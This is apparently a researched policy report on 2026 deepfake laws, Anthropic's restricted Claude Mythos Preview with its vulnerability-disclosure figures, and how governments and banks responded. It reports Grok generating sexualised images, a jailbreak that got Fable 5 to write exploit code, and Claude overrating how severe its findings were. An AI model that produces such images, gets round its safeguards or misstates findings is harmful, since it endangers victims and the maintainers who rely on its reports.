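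The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, though four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. On 30 September its Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by *unanimous consent*, a procedure that avoids a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected, asking whether satire from *The Onion* or the AI images that President Trump often shares might break the law. Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is," according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

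NO FAKES faced free speech objections, and for several months its prospects also depended partly on a separate argument about the powers of the states. Blackburn had spent the summer trying to include it in a larger package with children's online safety, age checks and limits on state AI laws. Congress had been fighting over those limits since 2025, and Cruz told Trump that the package could not pass the Senate.

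Cruz had been on the other side of the same procedure. In 2024 he asked for unanimous consent to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Senator Cory Booker objected. The Senate Commerce Committee criticized the objection in *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked*. The bill still became law in May 2025. If a bill's supporters can get time for an ordinary vote, one objection only delays it. TAKE IT DOWN was easier to support because it covers only intimate images, and few senators want to defend publishing those without consent, whereas a general right over voices and faces affects comedians, film-makers and political campaigns.

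### Grok and the European ban

The EU acted faster than Congress, in response to a feature that a company had released. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI let its chatbot Grok edit pictures on X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how users made enormous numbers of sexualised images of women and girls. Regulators opened investigations under existing rules on platforms and personal data. But the platform rules do not cover separate apps that produce such images, and the AI Act's list of banned practices did not include making them.

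In November 2025, before the scandal, the European Commission had already proposed a bill to amend the AI Act, mainly to postpone and simplify companies' duties. The European Parliament and the member states added a ban on nudification to this bill, agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and had it in force by 27 July. That was just before some of the duties they wanted to postpone would have begun, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The deadline gave everyone a reason to finish, which also sped up the ban. The ban began to apply about eleven months after the scandal.

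The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers systems intended to make such images, and also general systems that will foreseeably and repeatedly make them because the provider has not installed adequate safeguards. Providers may still develop the technical ability, but they may not put a system on the market that lets people use it to make these images. In effect, the EU requires providers to withhold nudification features. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

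The ban covers only realistic pictures of intimate body parts or sexual activity. Seck and Maier noted while it was still a proposal that many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis. The final text kept that limit, so the ban would not cover some of the pictures that caused the scandal behind it.

### Labelling by law

Two of the measures address the lost labels and metadata that made platforms unreliable at identifying AI video. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required people and companies that publish deepfakes to label them, with some exceptions, and providers of AI generators to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, though the Commission had wanted to give them until February 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to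 comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

China's measures are more specific about what platforms must do. A platform must check an uploaded file for hidden metadata and label the post as AI-generated if it finds any. If there is no metadata but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must label it as possibly so. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected. The three labels show how strong the platform's evidence is, which a single "AI" label does not. The measures also forbid maliciously removing the labels, though a platform will often be unable to tell who removed them.

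### What lawmakers gave as their reasons

The official documents explaining these measures cite harm that had already happened. The FCC's ruling refers to news stories about the Biden call and criminals who imitate relatives in distress. In her accompanying statement, Rosenworcel also mentioned a dental plan advertisement with a fake Tom Hanks and a "vile video" of Taylor Swift. Neither the ruling nor the statements by Rosenworcel and her colleague Geoffrey Starks mention a system that a developer was holding back. The EU justified its ban by citing the "deployment and widespread use" of systems that make intimate images, so it too was responding to systems that had already been released.

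The American debates followed the same pattern. As Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) summarised it, the case for NO FAKES starts from a song that faked the voices of Drake and The Weeknd and from fake images of Swift. On the Senate floor, Blackburn talked about online scams and creators in Tennessee. Cruz's case for TAKE IT DOWN was about teenagers.

OpenAI's public preview of Voice Engine came too late to cause the FCC ruling, the ELVIS Act or the New Hampshire law. Its private demonstrations to policymakers began a few months before the FCC opened its inquiry, so one of them could have made an official more worried. But nothing indicates that the FCC's commissioners saw one, and voice-cloning scams had already been in the news for months, which is enough to explain the inquiry.

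For the later measures, the evidence that OpenAI's previews had little influence is weaker. It is mostly that no official seems to have credited the previews, while several named the Biden call or Grok. A senator who wants votes will describe a victim rather than a company's blog post, even if the post alarmed her staff. Journalists did notice the Voice Engine preview, which GZERO Media called "a warning shot". Still, the lack of any mention by officials counts against the previews' influence, and all the measures in the table would probably exist in much the same form if OpenAI had never announced Voice Engine or Sora.

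### Enforcement

The best-known enforcement case relied little on the FCC's new ruling. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million over the Biden calls, but under a separate law against faking caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges. The calls came before the ruling, so only the behavior of later callers can show whether it deters people, and nobody seems to have measured that.

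The FTC has only recently been able to enforce the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In its May 2026 guidance, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC reminded platforms that they had had a year to prepare and said it was investigating violations. It also opened a website for complaints and sent warning letters, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If each ignored request counts as one violation, a site that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million, a serious sum for a small site but trivial for the largest ones.

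It is too early to judge the European rules. The nudification ban had been in force for three days by 5 December, and some governments may not have given the national authorities, its main enforcers, the staff and money they need. The September audit of platforms' labels cannot show whether the EU's marking duty works, because generators already on sale in August did not have to comply until December.

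### Waiting for an incident

Lawmakers who wait for an incident at least know what harm they are addressing. A law written in 2023 to keep realistic AI video out of the next year's elections would have missed the fake Biden call, which was audio. Real cases also make it easier to agree. Commissioners and commenters could all accept that a fake president should not tell voters to stay home, but senators still disagree about which imitations a general right over voices should forbid. A broad rule that turns out to be wrong also does harm, some of it to comedians and film-makers.

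The objection is that people get hurt first, most clearly in the case of intimate images. Nudification apps became popular in 2017, and by 2026 people had downloaded apps for making deepfake pornography more than 705 million times, according to Euronews (2026). The EU's ban came nine years after the apps became popular. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the ban, admitted that "for too long, victims were left to seek a remedy" after finding such an image (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Removing a picture within 48 hours also does little for a girl whose classmates have already saved it.

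The objection is convincing for intimate images, because lawmakers already had evidence of the harm. Women had been reporting it for years, and what changed in January 2026 was that it happened in public, on one of the world's largest platforms. Waiting was easier to defend for robocalls, where the damage was limited and the FCC already had a law it could use. Congress had written that law 33 years earlier to deal with recorded sales calls, and it covered cloned voices only because it used the word "artificial" without defining it.

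## Were software flaws fixed while Claude Mythos Preview was restricted?

In April 2026, Mozilla shipped a Firefox release that fixed 271 vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview had found. Projects with fewer paid engineers did much worse. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of *open-source software* (code that anyone may read, use and change) and knew of patches for 629 of them.

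### The decision of 7 April

Before the announcement, Anthropic spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities unknown to software makers. Anthropic wrote that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had fixed both before Anthropic described them, but over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found by then were still unpatched.

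An *exploit* is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, and writing one used to take rare skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits had worried them most in testing. The model could turn vulnerabilities into parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Anthropic restricted the model because it had no safeguards strong enough to stop customers misusing this ability, and it believed no other company had them either. It also wanted to give other organisations time to repair their software.

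Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. In June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

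Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. For everyone else, the relevant delay lasted until June, when Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, became generally available.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

A vulnerability has to pass through several hands before a repair protects anyone. Anthropic publishes a running count of this process for open-source software. At 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures:

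1. Claude examines a project's code and produces *candidates*, meaning every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability. It had produced 37,966.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. This step is called *triage*. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 valid.
3. The project's maintainers receive a private report. They had received 5,087, of which 1,862 had been through triage and 3,225 had not.
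4. The maintainers write a patch, test it and release it. Anthropic knew of 629.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the new version. Anthropic's count stops before this step.

Maintainers had therefore patched 12% of the vulnerabilities reported to them, which is under 2% of the candidates. The second percentage is a poor measure of the danger because the outside firms had not reviewed five out of six candidates, and some of those will turn out to be harmless or duplicates. The 12% is a better measure of the maintainers' progress, but it is still rough. Nearly two-thirds of the reports were sent without an independent check, so some describe flaws that do not exist, and Anthropic may miss repairs that projects make without announcing them.

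Much of the delay occurs before maintainers are involved. Of the 6,009 findings the firms judged valid, only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed vulnerabilities are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the first version of the count to a security mailing list in May. His message, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, makes it possible to compare the two dates:

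| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch had doubled, but the backlog had tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week from Anthropic and released about 23 patches a week.

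In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: the reports were recent, and the industry customarily allows 90 days for a repair; Anthropic probably didn't know about some patches; and maintainers had too much to do. By November, every report in the May count was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches in the November figures had fixed flaws from the May count, about 60% of that count would still have had no known patch. Some of the reports may have been wrong, and Anthropic later stopped counting duplicates, but the 90-day custom cannot explain most of a gap that size.

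The count also combines the findings of several Claude models, so it does not measure what Mythos Preview alone achieved. It leaves out the partners' own code.

### Companies that repair their own code

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the fullest account of a repair effort. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs fixed in the April release as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High-severity bugs can be triggered by ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page.

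More than 100 people contributed code to this work, and others sorted reports, tested repairs and managed the releases. Mozilla had also started early. After Anthropic sent it a first batch of bugs in February, its engineers built a system that has a model check one file after another, tests each suspected bug by running the code, and passes confirmed bugs into the normal repair process. They developed it with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, and only had to switch models when Mythos Preview arrived.

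Firefox is also open-source, so being open-source does not explain why other projects were slow. Mozilla employs people who know the code, sets its own release dates and can tell its staff to drop other work.

Mozilla's experience is also some of the best evidence that the new model made a difference. Work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in an earlier version of Firefox, and the April release contained about twelve times as many. The comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because Mozilla was improving its method at the same time and credits both. No human team could have found so many bugs so quickly, although The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quoted Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any one of them.

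Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites and applications, ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 collections of its own code. Anthropic reported that this turned up 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Cloudflare wrote in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) that it had assessed every vulnerability and fixed those that needed it, but it didn't say how many it had fixed.

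Cloudflare was wary of the rush to patch faster. Some security teams had told it they were trying to have each patch running within two hours of a vulnerability's publication. If it takes a day to test whether a patch breaks anything, a team can meet that target only by skipping the tests. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few of them fixed the original bug but broke something else.

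Other companies also sped up. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Microsoft expected its monthly batches of patches to keep growing. But Anthropic did not say how many of their 10,000 serious vulnerabilities the partners had fixed, so outsiders cannot calculate a share to compare with the 12%.

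Companies used Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells for checking their own code, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. As a rough comparison, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code at once, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on a volunteer and a private exchange of messages. Claude Security used Opus 4.7, which anyone could pay to use, so these repairs did not require access to Mythos Preview.

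### Why volunteers were slower

On the day of the announcement, Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, wrote that open-source maintainers had never been under more stress. Few of them became maintainers to sort bug reports and test patches. In *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026), he hoped that AI would supply fixes along with the reports, and said that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a previously sceptical Linux maintainer, now found some AI-written patches "pretty good".

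Answering a report takes much more work than producing one. The maintainer has to reproduce the problem, work out whether an attacker could reach it, and write a fix that does not break other programs that rely on the code. Until recently, most AI-written reports were wrong, and maintainers spent hours finding that out.

Anthropic found that serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch. By November, the average project on its list had received seven or eight reports. At two weeks each, a small team fixing them one at a time would need about 15 weeks, longer than the customary 90 days before disclosure. Teams can work on several at once, but they also have to handle reports from other people. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

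The maintainers' request was sensible as long as nobody else could find the same vulnerabilities. In that case, another report doesn't make anyone safer until someone has time to act on it, and it may distract from a repair already under way. But the longer the maintainers wait, the more likely an attacker with a similar model is to find the flaw first.

Anthropic's support was much better suited to finding vulnerabilities than to repairing them, because the company offered 25 times as much in credits as it gave in cash. Volunteers can use credits to get a model's help with patches, but they need cash to take a month off work to write them.

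In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It began offering maintainers a free service, OSS Scanner, which sends them the model's reports directly, without going through the outside firms. Projects have to request the service, and a finding has no publication deadline unless Anthropic later confirms it.

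Early evidence on the quality of these reports is mixed. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which security specialists checked 97 serious findings. They accepted 85, rejected one, and found that the other 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption program, said the reports were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people".

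The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had a worse experience. Of 34 reports they had published by early November, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had not yet decided on the other nine. Their results and the specialists' can both be right. The specialists looked only at findings the scanner had rated serious, and judged whether each met Anthropic's criteria. Maintainers also consider whether a problem matters given how people are supposed to use the program, and Anthropic admits that its reports can be wrong about the intended use.

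Even if its reports are accurate, the service would not help the projects that are furthest behind. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities.

### VulnCheck's criticisms

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, is the most persistent critic of Anthropic's figures. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers are using, so it gains when customers conclude that most new findings do not matter. But much of Garrity's evidence comes from Anthropic's own *ledger*, a public list of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic keeps the details of each entry secret until the disclosure period ends.

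In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity noted that the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September, and called this a "staggering failure". Anthropic's main count is much higher at 629, up about 200 since September. Timing probably explains at least part of the difference, since Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. So the claim that maintainers fixed only 15 vulnerabilities in two months is almost certainly wrong.

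However, timing cannot explain the whole difference. Anthropic already knew of 421 patches in early September. Under its usual rule, most should have been public by November, but the ledger showed barely half that number. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly addresses this doubt by explaining that the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix. A high rate therefore shows that the model seldom reports a bug that does not exist, but it does not show that a maintainer will find the report useful. Anthropic also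 disclosed that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings, so some overworked maintainers had apparently received the same vulnerability twice. It removed these duplicates from the November totals.

His criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that severe. Maintainers may have reason to play down flaws in their own work, but Anthropic's May figures also suggest that the model's ratings were inflated. Of 1,752 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, agreed with that assessment for about 62%. Inflated ratings do harm when time is short, because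 a maintainer who starts with the flaws rated critical will spend much of the week on problems that could have waited.

Slow reporting also has drawbacks. In June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) identified 18 vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. He estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate vulnerabilities at its pace so far. He also called the ledger "a meaningful first step" and noted that other organisations face the same problem less publicly. By November, the number of unreported candidates had grown from about 21,400 to about 32,900.

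VulnCheck's last argument uses *CVEs*, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Garrity credited Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 published in 2026, or about 0.5%, and found that attackers had used only two of those 442. The 0.5% share proves little because one CVE can cover many bugs. Mozilla, for example, grouped the Firefox bugs it had found itself, including the 271, under three entries. The small number of attacks also proves little, because it would be expected if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger or if maintainers had repaired the flaws before criminals learnt of them.

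### A record in June

The research group Epoch AI counted the security vulnerabilities (CVEs) published by 21 major software makers and open-source organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and Linux. In June these organisations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities as in any month before the Mythos Preview announcement.

Large software makers usually publish a vulnerability when they have a patch ready, so a rise in published vulnerabilities usually means more patches. The June figure is therefore better evidence of repair than a list of candidates, and it covers some of the company code that Anthropic's count leaves out.

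Epoch AI warns that part of the jump may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. The announcement could have prompted that interest even at companies that never used the model. OpenAI had also begun a similar effort with its own models. At least seven of the 21 organisations were Glasswing launch partners or part of their corporate groups. Comparing them with the others might show how much early access mattered, but Epoch AI's summary gives only the combined figure.

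### What the restriction contributed

Whether the repairs came in time depends on whether one thinks attackers lacked the ability to find vulnerabilities or the ability to exploit them. Other models were already good at finding them. When Cloudflare ran those models through the same system it used for Mythos Preview, they found a fair number of the same bugs but usually could not turn them into a complete attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* similarly concluded that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 8 June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that some open-source models were finding bugs at a similar level.

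If early June was the deadline, Mozilla met it about seven weeks early. Two weeks before the deadline, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's count. If attackers had to wait longer for a model as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, more of the later repairs were in time, but the great majority of the reported vulnerabilities still had no known patch in November.

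Cause is easier to establish here than for Voice Engine or Sora. Each of the 5,087 reports described a specific problem in a specific program, and maintainers released their patches after receiving a report, with exceptions such as Garrity's 18. Other researchers would have found some of these vulnerabilities eventually, but few of the repairs would have come when they did without Anthropic's reports.

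Unlike the GPT-2 delay, the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a real head start, even if many of them could not make full use of it. Anthropic could have sent the vulnerability reports without restricting the model, but in April 2026 almost none of the vulnerabilities it knew about had a patch. An immediate release would have given attackers the same tool as the people trying to fix them.

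### Patches that nobody has installed

Releasing a patch can put people who do not install it at greater risk, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Axios reported that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox security patches. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect users who are slow to update. It published the reports early for a small sample of the bugs it had just fixed, to show other software makers how serious the problem was.

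Most cyberattacks already use known vulnerabilities that the victim has not patched, according to Axios. Even careful companies can be slow to patch, because their technical staff often have to test a patch in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require shutting a system down for a while. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the new models favour defenders, but only if defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

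Getting a fix to users is fairly easy for a browser, which can download its own updates. It is harder for code that other companies build into their products. Mythos Preview found a critical vulnerability in wolfSSL, an encryption library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. The flaw could have let a criminal set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to a visitor. The library's maintainers have patched it, and Anthropic counts this as a success. But a device remains vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the patched version in an update and the owner installs it, and there is no public data on how many devices have been updated.

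Anthropic and Cloudflare therefore both recommend defences that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time. Anthropic's list includes requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs so that staff can notice an intruder. Cloudflare advises designing software so that a flaw in one part does not give an attacker access to the rest.

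## How did governments and banks respond to the hacking and cryptography warnings of 2026?

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell held a meeting about the model, to which they had summoned the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to be sure the banks knew what Mythos and similar models might do and were taking precautions. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders three days later.

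No official reacted this quickly to Voice Engine or Sora. Mythos almost certainly prompted the response, because the meetings were about it. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic was holding the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". He did not say what that would involve. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

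### Advice and orders

Britain began with advice. In May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, warned in a joint statement that the best AI models could already outdo a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost. They said that boards should understand the risk, firms should spend money on systems that suppliers no longer support, and technical staff should be able to repair more flaws, faster. But according to a footnote, the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations", so a bank that already met the existing rules had no new duty.

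The United States went further, at least for its own departments. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave most of them 30 days to act. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of important infrastructure to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. This could spare overworked maintainers some duplicate reports. Other officials had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The order provided no new money, but it required the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had any to spare.

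The order was voluntary for AI developers, who could give the government access to their most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The order specified that this part did not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

Eight days later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for civilian federal agencies, issued the clearest binding measure, a new directive on repairing security flaws. CISA (2026) told agencies to rank flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it allows. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reported that agencies must repair the most dangerous flaws within three days and others within periods of up to 60 days. Some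 can wait until the next major upgrade. When CISA tried the scheme at one large agency, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group, and the agency could defer more than 60%.

Sorting the reports into groups is sensible when there are more than anyone can process, but the groups will probably change. If a flaw takes a patient expert to exploit today, attackers will be able to automate the attack once a cheap model can do the same work, and the fix can no longer wait.

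CISA cited AI as a reason for the directive, but it almost certainly started work before Trump's order, which came only eight days earlier. The directive also builds on two older ones. One of those set deadlines but didn't penalise agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Cloud companies that sell to the government must follow matching rules by 7 December, under a notice from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves their services.

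The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned about AI and cyberattacks in late June. The EU's financial supervisory authorities backed the warning, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). On 7 July, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In the letter, the ECB (2026) said it expected "immediate and proactive measures".

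The ECB required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, according to *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a notice from the Austrian regulator FMA. The plan had to cover both urgent work on Mythos-class models and longer-term changes. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains that the ECB relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an existing EU law on how financial firms protect their computer systems. Like the FCC with cloned voices, the ECB could act within months because it did not need a new law.

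| Date in 2026 | Action | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs | None; a warning in person |
| May | British authorities publish advice for financial firms | No new expectations |
| 2 June | Trump's executive order | Binding on departments, voluntary for AI developers |
| 10 June | CISA sets patching deadlines | Binding on civilian federal agencies |
| Late June | European Systemic Risk Board issues a warning | A formal warning, with no deadline for individual banks |
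| 7 July | ECB asks 110 banks for action plans | A supervisor's demand, due 31 October |

The ECB's letter probably did more than the British advice to make banks give the subject higher priority, because a bank can hardly ignore its supervisor. But even a good plan repairs nothing until the bank carries it out, and the plans were due almost seven months after the Mythos announcement and nearly five months after Fable 5 first went on general release.

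### Banks without the model

JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, but in May the euro area's banks still had no access to Mythos Preview. Frank Elderson, the ECB's second most senior supervision official, told them that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) also cited a Reuters report that large American banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses.

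That report is some of the best evidence that banks used the delay for repairs, because it describes work they did on actual systems as a result of having access to the model. But "scores" could mean sixty weaknesses or several hundred, and the report doesn't give their severity or the number that the banks finished fixing.

Elderson was right that banks could do a great deal without Mythos. They could install existing patches, replace unsupported systems, and search their own code with commercially available models. But they couldn't find out which additional flaws a stronger model would expose. Comparing American and European banks could show how much that mattered, if supervisors published the figures.

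Banks also complained that supervision was interfering with repairs. AFME, a trade body for banks in Europe, asked supervisors to change their plans for the year so that specialist staff could concentrate on repairs. It also asked them to tolerate more downtime, because banks may have to interrupt a service to patch it. Trade bodies usually welcome less supervision, but the conflict is real, because the engineers who answer an inspector's questions may also be the ones who install the patches, and a supervisor that wants faster repairs cannot also expect every service to run without interruption.

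### Power, water and health

The June expansion of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on the day Trump signed his order, added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations. The first group had included few organisations of these kinds. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, so some probably started well after the announcement.

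Many Glasswing members were suppliers whose code other organisations use. Choosing them made sense because a small water company can install an update from its supplier even if it has nobody who can use Mythos Preview. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the programme's roughly 200 members would be one in a thousand.

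### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against hacking. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

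The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learnt of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It objected that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

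Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had found that, with the right prompts, Fable 5 would identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model on sale since the previous year.

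Anthropic has an interest in this version, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it. If it is right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers. But the government could not have been sure on 12 June that the jailbreak was minor, so a short pause while experts checked would have been reasonable. An order based on nationality was a clumsy way to get that pause, because an American criminal could have used the same method.

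The government restored access in stages. It let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and agreed to take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse.

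The shutdown lasted a little under three weeks and led Anthropic to improve its own product. It gave banks and utilities no obvious help, and it took Mythos 5 away from defenders who had just received it. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. The shutdown also showed foreign banks the risk of depending on an American model for their defence, since Washington could cut off access in an afternoon.

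### The attacks of autumn

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers. They used existing methods, but more quickly, cheaply and persistently. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

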